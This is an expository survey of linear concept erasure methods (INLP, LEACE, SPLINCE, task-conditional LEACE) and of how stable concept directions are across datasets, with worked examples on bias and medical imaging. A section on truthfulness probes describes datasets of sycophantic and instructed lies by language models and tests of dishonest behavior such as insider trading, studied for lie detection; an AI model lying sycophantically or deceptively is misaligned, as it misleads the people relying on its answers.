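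For the main test, they first trained a classifier that could not have learned to use the concept, because the concept had the same value in every training example. For MultiNLI, for example, they trained only on examples whose hypotheses had no negation words. They then froze the classifier and its encoder and applied 20 rounds of INLP to the representations. A method that removes only the concept should not change this classifier's predictions.

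On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to random guessing for every κ above 0.5, even when the labels were only weakly correlated (κ = 0.6). On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on these real datasets did not fall this far when the labels were uncorrelated (κ = 0.5). On the synthetic texts, accuracy eventually reached 50% even at κ = 0.5, though it fell faster at higher values. Correlation between the labels can't explain the synthetic result at κ = 0.5, but that result is consistent with the proof that enough projections can remove everything.

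A fall in the frozen classifier's accuracy doesn't prove that the task information was gone, because a projection can move information to where the old weights no longer detect it. When Kumar and colleagues retrained the classifier after every round, accuracy fell less, but for κ above 0.8 it still dropped by more than 20% on the synthetic texts, MultiNLI and the dialect tweets.

One remedy is to stop early, and Ravfogel and colleagues suggest watching the main task's accuracy to decide when. On the synthetic texts with κ = 0.8, the frozen classifier's accuracy first dropped in round seven. By then, changing a text's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP, so stopping there would leave a classifier that depends on the concept more than the original did. With retraining, accuracy first dropped in round nine, when the effect of length was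 about 10 points.

The same test undermines amnesic probing, in which a drop in performance after erasure counts as evidence that the model used the erased property. In the test, performance dropped even though the classifier had never used the property. Comparing the drop with the effect of removing random directions doesn't solve the problem, because random directions rarely contain much of the correlated task information.

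### Measuring reliance on the concept

On real texts, nobody can simply switch a concept on and off, so Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score. It uses the minority examples, those on which the task label and the concept label disagree. In the biographies these would be the male nurses and female surgeons. A classifier that relies on the correlation should do badly on them. If Acc(f) is the accuracy of a classifier f on these examples and Acc* is the accuracy of a clean classifier, the score is

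ψ(f) = |1 − Acc(f)/Acc*|.

The clean classifier is again trained only on examples with a single value of the concept. If it gets 80% of the minority examples right and f gets 60%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic texts, where the effect of changing the length could be measured, the score's correlation with that effect was 0.83.

The absolute value doesn't show which way the classifier errs. In the noisy example with 80% agreement, a profession classifier is right about 84% of the atypical people before erasure and 95% after LEACE. Its score is then 0.12 because it does unusually well on these people. A classifier with 74% accuracy on them would also score 0.12, although it errs in the opposite direction. Reporting the accuracy for each of the four groups would show the direction.

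Kumar and colleagues used the score to evaluate adversarial removal. On MultiNLI, adversarial training gave lower scores than ordinary training for every κ, but the scores stayed well above zero. On the two Twitter datasets, it did not reduce the score significantly. They tried eight strengths for the adversarial part, and none brought the score to zero on the real data. When they started with a clean MultiNLI classifier, its score rose during adversarial training.

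The probe's accuracy did not reveal this. On MultiNLI it stopped falling at a level that rose with κ, as it would for a clean representation. In a further check, probes trained on representations with no negation feature did no better than chance when the labels were uncorrelated, but their accuracy rose with κ, so they seemed to detect a concept that was absent.

### Replies to the critique

Ravfogel, the first author of *Null It Out*, accepts that INLP relies on correlation, not causation, and notes that earlier work on these methods had acknowledged this. Ravfogel says that one can certainly construct cases where INLP finds a subspace substantially different from the true one, but considers the methods effective in practice and adds that researchers can try to measure how robust the subspace is.

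The experiments only partly support this reply. Kumar and colleagues constructed the correlations by resampling, and the highest values of κ are more extreme than many natural ones. But the texts and models were real, and on MultiNLI a κ of 0.6 was enough to ruin the frozen classifier after 20 rounds. INLP also reduced accuracy in Shao, Ziser and Cohen's tests on the biographies, which were not resampled, though it narrowed the gap between men and women more than SAL did. Whether INLP counts as effective there depends on how much accuracy a user is willing to give up.

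Belrose and colleagues accept the critique of INLP and offer LEACE as the remedy. They describe the harm as "collateral damage" to useful parts of the representation that are orthogonal to the concept, and note that INLP removes far more dimensions than LEACE. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found a similar difference: INLP removed 240 to 779 directions, compared with 12 to 45 for mean projection and LEACE.

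According to Ravfogel, INLP needs so many rounds because the direction most useful to a classifier for predicting a label is not necessarily the one whose removal hides the label best. A later project began as an attempt to prove that INLP removes the best possible directions, but the claim turned out to be false for classification.

### Which problems LEACE shares

LEACE uses the average over all examples, so a few unusual ones near a boundary have little influence. Suppose that all four groups are equally large in the modified example, where atypical people have a gender coordinate of ±1.5. The probe with the largest margin is still tilted by 14 degrees, but the mean representations of women and men differ only in the gender coordinate, so LEACE leaves the profession coordinate unchanged.

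With the original proportions and coordinates, the comparison reverses, and the probe's first direction is less mixed with profession than LEACE's. The probe with the largest margin uses only gender, but the difference between the class means, which LEACE uses, is tilted 31 degrees toward profession because women are more often nurses. INLP loses this advantage in its second round, when it removes profession as well.

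LEACE also avoids the damage from repeated projections. If the labels are uncorrelated and the task has its own coordinates, as in the example, LEACE preserves all the task information. With INLP, by contrast, accuracy on the synthetic texts collapsed even at a κ of 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues did not test LEACE, but the example shows how it would affect a frozen classifier that uses only the profession coordinate. After LEACE, that coordinate contains w − 0.6z, so changing a person's gender shifts the score by 1.2, although it had no effect before. With noise, accuracy falls from 84% to 71%. LEACE therefore fails the test that a clean classifier should stay clean, even though it removes only one direction and makes the smallest edit that guards the label.

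Retraining a linear classifier can't repair this damage, because He and colleagues' proof covers every linear score that still carries information about the task. The damage comes from the goal of linear guardedness. In this example, a clean representation of profession predicts gender with 80% accuracy. Under Kumar and colleagues' causal standard, there is nothing left to erase, but guardedness requires removing all of that predictive power. A better algorithm for guardedness can reduce the unnecessary damage but can't satisfy both standards.

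The size of the conflict depends on the data. For the biographies, LEACE barely reduced accuracy at predicting occupations, but the linear classifier for collapsed lungs lost more than half of its advantage over guessing in every comparison of treated patients with healthy ones. Two later methods change the constraints on the eraser to address this conflict. He et al. erase the concept within each stratum, and *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) keeps the guardedness condition and also requires the covariance with the task label to stay the same.

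## Can a different target or different data keep the correlated information?

LEACE uses only the labels of the concept it erases, so it cannot separate gender from the information about profession that correlates with gender. Most proposed remedies add labels for the property that should stay, then change either what the eraser must remove or the data used to fit it.

We can compare them using the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, in which LEACE turned (z, w) into (0, w − 0.6z). Here z stands for gender and w for profession, and the two agree for 80% of people.

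### Keeping the covariance with the task

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, introduces an eraser called SPLINCE. It needs a task label W, such as profession, for every example used to fit it. The edit multiplies the (centered) representation X by a matrix P that meets two conditions:

Cov(PX, Z) = 0 and Cov(PX, W) = Cov(X, W).

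SPLINCE uses a matrix that makes the representations linearly guarded for the concept Z and leaves their covariance with the task label unchanged. Among all matrices that meet both conditions, it uses the one that changes the representations least. Such a matrix exists unless the representations' covariances with Z and with the task label share a direction.

In the example, SPLINCE turns (z, w) into

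(0.6, 1) × (w − 0.6z)/0.64.

After SPLINCE's edit, the covariance with profession is still (0.6, 1). But the only quantity left is w − 0.6z, the same one LEACE leaves. SPLINCE restores the covariance by scaling that quantity up and placing it along a different direction.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove a similar general result. LEACE and SPLINCE send the same directions to zero, so a reversible linear map converts the output of one into the output of the other. A linear model retrained on either output can compensate for that map, so it makes identical predictions after both erasers if its loss has a single minimum and the training includes no regularization (a penalty on large weights). The published abstract of *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* correctly describes SPLINCE as "exactly preserving" the covariance with a target label, but a retrained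 linear model gets no more information from SPLINCE's output than from LEACE's.

The difference can matter when the training is regularized or when nobody retrains the model. In one test, the task was to recognize professors in biographies sampled so that 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not. LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance with the task, and SPLINCE kept all of it. The researchers then retrained a regularized classifier and tested it on biographies with no link between gender and profession. SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE grew as the link in the training data grew stronger. The advantage disappeared when they weakened the regularization, as the theorem predicts. On the full set of biographies, which covers 28 professions, retrained classifiers reached 81.6% accuracy after either eraser.

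They also applied SPLINCE to the last layer of Llama language models without any retraining. They wanted to remove stereotypes about professions, such as plumbers being men, while keeping facts, such as a waitress being a woman. For Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's factual gender score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7 before erasure, by 12.1 after LEACE and by 24.3 after SPLINCE. Both erasers removed most of the effect of stereotypes. SPLINCE exaggerated the factual effect in this model, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee unchanged behavior. For Llama 3 8B, the factual effect fell from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLINCE and to 7.7 with LEACE.

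### Estimating the concept and the task together

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that sacrifices guardedness to preserve task information. The method also needs both concept and task labels for every example. It jointly trains two linear classifiers, one for the concept and one for the task, and forces their weight vectors to be perpendicular.

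One round may leave some task information in the concept direction. The method therefore keeps projecting out the task direction and retraining both classifiers until it finds no further task direction. It then erases the concept direction from the last round, which is perpendicular to every task direction it found, and looks for the next concept direction in the same way. A direction counts as part of the concept only if it predicts the concept better than guessing the majority label does, and better than it predicts the task. INLP applies only the first rule, so it goes on to remove profession once gender is gone.

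In the example, this removes z and leaves (0, w). Profession is intact, but it still predicts gender correctly for 80% of people.

Holstege and colleagues repeated Kumar and colleagues' test with a classifier that had never learned to use the concept. This time the concept was a "!!" at the end of the hypothesis in MultiNLI. Joint estimation left the classifier's accuracy intact, while INLP and LEACE reduced it, especially when the concept and task were more strongly correlated. In artificial data with known features, LEACE made the concept's label unpredictable but left information about the underlying feature. That information became visible in test data where concept and task were uncorrelated, as information about gender does in the example.

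The method relies on the two subspaces being perpendicular. It did better than other erasers on photographs of birds and faces, especially when the correlation was strong. With an ordinary BERT classifier trained on data that included the "!!", it did only about as well as LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that training had made the two concepts overlap in BERT's representations. If so, making the directions perpendicular would assign the shared part to one concept or the other.

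### Regression on many labels

Profession is rarely the only property correlated with the target concept. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) estimates directions for 256 visual concepts at once, such as "red", "round" and "metal", by fitting a regression that predicts the representation from all 256 labels. The coefficients for "red" estimate how the representation changes when an object is red and its other labeled properties stay the same, whereas a difference between group means does not hold those properties fixed.

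If Y is the matrix of centered labels, with a row per image and a column per concept, and X the matrix of centered representations, the directions are the rows of

B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀX/n.

YᵀX/n contains the covariances that LEACE would use. Multiplying by the inverse corrects them for the correlations among the labels, and the small constant α keeps the result stable when labels are rare or nearly identical. In the example, this correction changes the covariance of the representation with gender from (1, 0.6) to (1, 0), apart from a small effect of α.

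The regression needs a label for every concept on every image. Zhou and Gerych had a multimodal language model answer all 256 questions for each of 18,211 training images, about 4.7 million judgments, and they warn that the labels may contain the model's errors. The regression also can't correct for a concept missing from the list.

With the same representations, regression reduced the typical cosine between two concept directions from 0.171 to 0.111. Training a small network to push the directions further apart reduced it to 0.057. The resulting directions were worse at detecting their own concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.868 compared with 0.907 for group means. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Group means do better because they include correlated information, which helps predict the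 label.

Zhou and Gerych did not test erasure. They consider group means useful for suppressing anything that predicts the group. Projecting out a regression direction would instead keep the labeled correlates, so the concept would still be predictable from them.

### Balancing the data

Another option is to keep LEACE and fit it to data in which the labels don't correlate, as with balanced contrast pairs. Each example gets the weight

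P(Z = z) P(W = w) / P(Z = z, W = w),

which is the share its group would have if the labels were independent, divided by the share it actually has. In the example, female nurses and male surgeons get a weight of 0.625, and male nurses and female surgeons get 2.5. The weighted covariance with gender is then (1, 0), so LEACE leaves (0, w).

Weighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few people. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 64% of the original sample. It would be 4% if gender and profession agreed for 99% of people. Discarding examples until the groups are equal is simpler but wastes more data. In the chest X-ray data, only 170 of 19,237 images show a tube without a collapsed lung, so a subset with four equal groups would contain 680 images, fewer than the 768 numbers in each representation.

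*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports an experiment in the opposite direction, in which the researchers made the dialect tweets progressively less balanced. Their eraser also targets nonlinear information. At the 80% setting, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The trade-off between removing dialect and keeping sentiment worsened as the sample became more skewed. They conclude that the trade-off depends heavily on how well the data used for erasure represent the true distribution.

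That caution applies to balanced samples too. If gender and profession are associated among the people someone later applies the eraser to, the representation (0, w) is not linearly guarded for them.

### Why overall and conditional guardedness conflict

He and colleagues distinguish two ways of inferring a sensitive attribute Z when the task label W is related to it. Imputation uses the task label alone. For example, anyone who knows that a patient has a collapsed lung can guess that the patient had a chest tube, without using a representation. Conditional leakage is the information the representation contains about Z among people who share a task label.

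He and colleagues' result about linear scores has a counterpart for whole representations: an eraser cannot remove all linear information about Z, both overall and within each stratum, and still leave a linear signal for an associated task. This follows from the covariance decomposition, which also holds after editing. With primes for the edited quantities, overall guardedness means that

(1 − q)c₀′ + qc₁′ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁′ − m₀′) = 0.

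Guardedness within each profession makes c₀′ and c₁′ zero, so the last term must be zero too. Because gender and profession are associated, ρ₁ − ρ₀ is not zero, so m₁′ must equal m₀′. Nurses and surgeons therefore have the same mean representation, and no linear classifier can learn to separate them.

This explains why SPLINCE doesn't resolve the conflict. It keeps the difference between nurses and surgeons by design, so it must leave gender linearly predictable within at least one profession.

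Nonlinear erasers face the same problem. If a representation is fully independent of gender but still contains information about profession, it must reveal something about gender to anyone who knows the profession. He et al. point out that this is a known conflict between two definitions of fairness.

A representation that is guarded overall can still reveal the protected concept within a stratum, even when the labels are unrelated. Suppose gender and profession are two independent coin flips, and the representation records only whether they match. The representation alone doesn't help predict gender, but anyone who also knows the profession can determine gender exactly.

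### LEACE with a two-part label

Because the two kinds of guardedness conflict, He and colleagues drop the overall one. Their eraser, task-conditional LEACE, is ordinary LEACE applied to a label with two parts:

- T₀ equals Z − ρ₀ for examples with W = 0, and 0 for all others.
- T₁ equals Z − ρ₁ for examples with W = 1, and 0 for all others.

Here ρ₀ and ρ₁ are again the average values of Z in the two strata. Among nurses, the average z is 0.6, so T₁ is 0.4 for women and −1.6 for men, and it is 0 for every surgeon. Subtracting the average means that T₁ can't pick up the difference between nurses and surgeons. Its covariance with the representation is just the covariance within the stratum, multiplied by the stratum's share of the data:

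Cov(X, T₁) = P(W = 1) c₁,

and likewise for T₀. LEACE then removes the directions of c₀ and c₁, at most two, with the smallest possible change to the representations. LEACE fitted to balanced data would remove only one direction, an average of the two, and that is not enough if gender looks different among nurses and among surgeons.

In the example, the result is (0.6w, w). Every nurse ends up at (0.6, 1) and every surgeon at (−0.6, −1), whatever their gender. The first coordinate is the best linear guess of gender from profession, so it adds no information beyond the profession itself.

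The table applies each method to the example, assuming that joint estimation and regression find the right directions.

| Method | Labels needed besides gender | Result for (z, w) | Guarded overall | Guarded within each profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | none | (0, w − 0.6z) | yes | no |
| SPLINCE | profession | (0.6, 1) × (w − 0.6z)/0.64 | yes | no |
| Joint subspace estimation | profession | (0, w) | no | yes |
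| Projecting out the regression direction | every correlate to be spared | (0, w) | no | yes |
| LEACE on balanced data | profession | (0, w) | no | yes |
| Task-conditional LEACE | profession | (0.6w, w) | no | yes |

The last four agree because the example is so simple. In general, only task-conditional LEACE guarantees guardedness within each stratum, and only for the data used to fit it. Fitting requires both labels for every example, but the fitted eraser is a single formula that needs no labels for new representations.

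### The chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested this on the same chest X-rays as LEACE, 19,237 images from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), which 3,196 images show, and the attribute is the presence of a chest tube, which 1,423 show. They fitted the erasers on one group of patients, trained the attackers on a second, and tested everything on a third. The table gives AUROCs for representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

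| | Before erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube within each diagnosis, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube overall, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

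The conditional version avoided 76% of the linear classifier's loss, and leakage within each diagnosis was nearly the same. Part of the recovered accuracy could come from the classifier still using tubes as a shortcut to the diagnosis. But it also did better on images without a tube, with an AUROC of 0.854 compared with 0.808 after LEACE.

Judging the erasers by the overall attack would be misleading. After LEACE, the data still reveals information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, since the attack within each diagnosis reaches an AUROC of 0.771. The overall attack can hide this because it reaches only 0.804, below the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone. It also makes the conditional version look worse than LEACE, because the conditional version deliberately keeps the link between tubes and collapsed lungs.

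Neither eraser gives much protection against nonlinear attackers. The linear attacker was slightly stronger after the conditional version, but only among patients without a collapsed lung, where the eraser had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 images with tubes. When He and colleagues fitted the conditional eraser on the same representations that the hospital would release, the linear attacker fell to about chance in both strata (0.502 and 0.483), compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE.

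A third method, which had been proposed for removing sensitive information from medical images, subtracts the average effect of a tube from every image that shows one. It did worse than no erasure, raising a neural network's AUROC for tubes within each diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944. The example suggests why. If a representation contained only w, the average difference between women and men would come entirely from profession. Subtracting that difference would turn w into w − 0.6z, introducing gender into data that had none.

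### Pairs of face attributes

Data from one hospital has only one strength of association, so He and colleagues also used CelebA. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept, and 85 pairs had enough images in all four groups. The pairs ranged from unrelated attributes to smiling and high cheekbones, for which β, the difference between the two shares, was 0.68. They fixed their hypotheses before looking at the main part of the data and tested representations from four models.

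After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label still detected the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the model. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage in place, most of it nonlinear.

He and colleagues had predicted that the conditional version would reduce the linear classifier's loss on pairs of images that differ in the erased attribute. The average loss fell from between 0.011 and 0.014 to between 0.004 and 0.007. The p-values for the four models were between 0.014 and 0.039, which would normally count as significant, but the researchers ran twelve tests, and with that many, some are likely to appear significant by chance. After the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, so the prediction was not confirmed. They had also predicted that conditional leakage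 would not rise noticeably, and that prediction held.

Despite the failure, the conditional version removed about two-thirds of the loss among the third of pairs with the strongest associations. It made almost no difference among the middle third and did slightly worse than LEACE among the weakest, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. This breakdown by strength was descriptive and not part of the formal test, but it fits the theory and the larger gain on the X-rays. When labels are weakly related, there is little reason to collect the extra ones.

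### A nonlinear eraser in a simulation

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, by Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, presents a method that needs no task labels. The method trains one network to compress each representation into a code and another to rebuild the representation from the code and the concept label. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the code and the concept. Because the second network receives the concept label separately, the code only has to contain everything else in the representation.

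They prove that this preserves all other information if the rebuilding is perfect, the code is independent of the concept, and the other information was independent of the concept to begin with. The last assumption fails for gender and profession, so they simulated what happens as it breaks down. Each artificial example had three hidden coordinates, U₀, U₁ and U₂. The concept had four equally common values, which depended on the score

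s = αU₀ + √(1 − α²) ε,

where ε is random noise. At α = 0 the concept is unrelated to the coordinates, and at α = 1 it is completely determined by U₀. They trained a new eraser for each of nine values of α.

A nonlinear probe could not predict the concept from the code much better than chance (25%) at any α. U₁ and U₂ remained almost perfectly recoverable. U₀ became steadily harder to recover as α increased, though most of it survived up to about α = 0.5. The eraser therefore removed only information that depended on the concept, and it removed more of that information as the dependence grew stronger.

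Similar limits apply to real text. Before erasing toxicity from a language model's representations of prompts, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham sorted the prompts into 20 topics. Topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They note that this correlation limits how far any method can erase toxicity without destroying content.

### Which inferences to allow

Choosing a target means deciding which inferences about the concept are acceptable. The hospital wants recipients to detect collapsed lungs, and anyone who can do that can also guess who had a chest tube. If the hospital accepts this, erasing tubes overall reduces accuracy to prevent an inference the hospital has already allowed. He et al. connect their approach to contextual integrity, the view that whether a flow of information violates privacy depends on its context and purpose.

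A company that ranks job applicants may instead want men and women to receive the same average score, whatever their occupations. It then needs overall guardedness and has to accept losing the correlated information. In medicine, the same goal can be harmful. He and colleagues suggest that erasing sex or race overall from medical representations would also suppress real differences between groups in how common a disease is.

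Conditional erasure treats the task label W as correct. If W records past hiring decisions that favored men, an eraser fitted within the strata of W keeps the information about gender in those decisions. The guarantee also applies only to W. A hospital that later shares the same X-rays for a different diagnosis would have to fit a new eraser, because patients with the new diagnosis may still differ on average depending on whether they had a tube.

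## Do different datasets or methods find the same subspace for one concept?

Two researchers who erase the same concept from the same model may remove different subspaces. This can happen because they drew different samples from one population, sampled different populations, or applied different methods to the same examples. More data of the same kind reduces only the disagreement caused by sampling from one population.

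Much of the evidence comes from concept activation vectors, which researchers use to explain image classifiers. To get the vector for "stripes", they collect pictures of stripes and random pictures, train a linear classifier to tell their representations apart, and take its weights. If moving a zebra picture's representation slightly along this vector raises the model's score for "zebra", they conclude that the model treats stripes as a sign of a zebra. These studies don't erase anything, but INLP projects out weight vectors of the same kind, so whatever makes the vectors unstable also affects what INLP removes.

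### Sampling noise

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much a vector changes when the concept examples stay the same but the random examples are redrawn. They prove that the vector's variance, summed over all coordinates, falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments with images, text and tables showed about this rate as N rose from 10 to 300. The same rate holds when the vector is the difference between the mean of the concept examples and the mean of the random examples. In their test on tabular data, this method gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computation.

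Their analysis leaves out the noise from the concept examples, which stay fixed. For a difference of means between n concept examples and N random ones, the total variance is

tr(Σ₁)/n + tr(Σ₀)/N,

where each trace is the sum of the coordinates' variances in one group. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used image collection, has only about 50 examples. If the two groups are equally spread out, raising N from 50 to 5,000 cuts the total variance only by about half. Repeated runs will then agree with one another, but on a vector that still contains the peculiarities of those 50 pictures.

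Noise also makes it hard to interpret a low cosine between two vectors. Suppose a representation has 768 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the true group means are 2 apart, and each group has 1,000 examples. The error in the estimated difference then has an expected squared length of 2 × 768/1,000 ≈ 1.5, compared with 4 for the true difference. Two independent estimates would have a cosine of about 4/(4 + 1.5) ≈ 0.72, even though they come from the same population. With 100,000 examples per group, the cosine would be above 0.99. Anyone who compares vectors from two datasets should therefore also compare vectors from two random halves of one dataset.

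Sampling noise causes an eraser to leak information about the concept on new data. After He and colleagues used LEACE to erase attributes from face photographs, a linear attacker could still predict those attributes slightly better than chance on photographs outside the fitting data.

### Different populations of examples

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one model that recognizes 365 kinds of scenes, using the labeled objects in two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. For the model's predictions of a hockey arena, the explanation was "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. They also used each collection to name what 123 of the model's neurons respond to, and 60 neurons got very different names. For example, one neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and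 "horse" with Pascal.

They then computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both collections. The vectors detected their concepts well within their own collection, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, and for "rock" it was slightly negative. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect this is because the collections differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures.

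Erasing "rock" by projecting out the ADE20k vector would leave almost the whole length of the Pascal vector. This gives good reason to doubt that an eraser fitted to one dataset will work on the other. It doesn't prove that the Pascal classifier would still work, because its accuracy also depends on how much the representations vary along each direction.

Some differences come from what accompanies a concept in the examples. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a model on each of three versions of a generated dataset of pictures of colored, textured shapes. When all combinations were equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When only triangles could be red, their cosine became slightly positive. When all triangles were red and nothing else was, no choice of examples from the dataset could separate the two concepts,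 and their vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

Even with the partial association, the vectors misleadingly suggested that "red" helped the model recognize striped triangles. The model correctly classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles, whatever their color. Erasing "red" with this vector would also remove some information about triangles. The vector for "red" tended to point away from the vectors for "blue" and "green" too, because each shape has only one color.

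The choice of examples that lack the concept matters too, as it does with contrast pairs. In a test with photographs of skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues first contrasted each medical feature with random images, and the classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using images that experts had labeled as lacking the feature instead raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. But the vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then often became the most similar, probably because both came from comparisons with the same images. If the mean representations of regular, irregular and absent vessels were all the same distance apart, for instance, the two differences from "absent" would have a cosine of 0.5, whatever that distance was.

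A vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the picture. When Nicolson and colleagues used only examples with stripes on the left, the vector had almost no weight on the parts of the representation that correspond to the right. An eraser fitted to such examples would probably miss stripes on the right.

A concept also has no single vector for the whole model. Nicolson and colleagues prove that adding a vector at one layer can match adding another vector at a later layer, for every input, only if the computation between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly along the first vector. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this condition. In one case, crosses appeared to count in favor of a class when tested with the "cross" vector at one layer and against it when tested with the vector at the next, although a classifier could detect shapes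 with over 93% accuracy at both. Such complete contradictions were uncommon, but an eraser fitted at one layer still shows only how the concept is represented at that layer.

### True and false statements

Language models offer a more direct test, because researchers have both compared and erased the directions for one concept in several populations. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked whether a model represents truth in the same way for different kinds of statements. They used five kinds:

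- definitional: "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical: whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is wrong

A language model wrote about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds, half of them false. The researchers removed poor ones by hand and adapted 4,000 ethical examples from an existing dataset.

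They added two datasets in which the label means something slightly different. In one, the lie is sycophantic, meaning that a model gives up its original answer to a science question because a user with impressive credentials prefers another. In the other, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie. They also used three existing tests of dishonest behavior, including one about insider trading.

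In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any of the five kinds worked well on the other four but barely detected the sycophantic and instruction-breaking lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on the instruction-breaking lies scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, which is consistent with its training data, where true statements are labeled as lies. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them.

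The ordinary cosine between probes was a poor guide to these results. It was near zero even for definitional and empirical statements, where transfer was almost perfect (0.99). Ying and colleagues therefore weight it by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

This is the correlation between the outputs of probes a and b on those data. It is barely affected by differences between the probes along directions in which the representations hardly vary. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The low cosines between the ADE20k and Pascal vectors may therefore overstate how differently those classifiers behave.

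The geometry also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base Llama model and 0.62 after the additional training that turns it into a chat model. An eraser fitted to facts would therefore probably leave more information about sycophantic lying in the chat model than in the base model.

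### Erasing truth in one domain

Ying and colleagues then used LEACE to erase truth for one kind of statement and trained new probes on the edited representations. The probes could not detect truth in the erased kind, as LEACE's guarantee implies, but probes trained on any other kind still classified that kind perfectly. For example, after the edit for empirical statements, a new probe could still learn truth in fiction. Some of the new probes still worked on certain kinds they were not trained on, but failed completely on others where probes had worked before the edit.

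This unevenness suggests that some directions are shared by only some of the domains. Suppose instead that there were one shared direction g and a separate direction sᵢ for each domain i, all perpendicular and of length 1. The difference between true and false statements in domain i would be g + sᵢ. If the representations are equally spread out in all directions, LEACE for domain 3 projects out g + s₃, which changes the difference in domain 1 to

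s₁ + ½(g − s₃).

Truth in domain 1 is still easy to read. The dot product between the differences in domains 1 and 2 falls from 1 to ½, as it does for every other pair of remaining domains. With one shared direction, transfer would therefore weaken by a similar amount everywhere, rather than stop for only some pairs.

Ying and colleagues also fitted a model that divides the results among directions shared by different groups of domains. It assigned the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. The exact weights are uncertain because the model assumes that LEACE removes everything the erased domain shares with others, and in the example half of g remains.

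They used a two-stage version of INLP to isolate the extremes. They first trained probes on all domains together and projected out one direction after another. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these worked well in their own domain and were near chance elsewhere.

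The joint probes are weaker evidence for a shared direction than the transfer between the five kinds is. If each domain had only its own direction and these directions did not interfere, their sum would still classify statements in every domain. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe may combine specific directions in this way. The specific directions, meanwhile, might reflect quirks of one dataset, such as how a language model tends to word false claims. The researchers varied the types of falsehood to reduce this risk but acknowledge that it remains.

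A further experiment tested whether a smaller Llama model uses these directions when it answers factual questions. Steering along the domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction, which best separates truth from falsehood across datasets, lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, and testing on factual questions favors directions learned from facts.

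### When a direction transfers

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) make the link between probes and transfer more exact with a theory of how networks learn concepts. In *How are linear representations learned?*, they consider a concept such as shape in two contexts, red objects and blue objects. Let u_red be the mean representation of red squares minus that of red circles, and u_blue the same difference for blue objects. The alignment coefficient α is the cosine between u_red and u_blue. If α is 1, shape has the same direction in both contexts.

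They show that a probe along u_red, with its threshold adjusted to blue objects, makes errors on blue objects at a rate of about

Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the probe's scores within a blue class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes the scores are roughly normally distributed.

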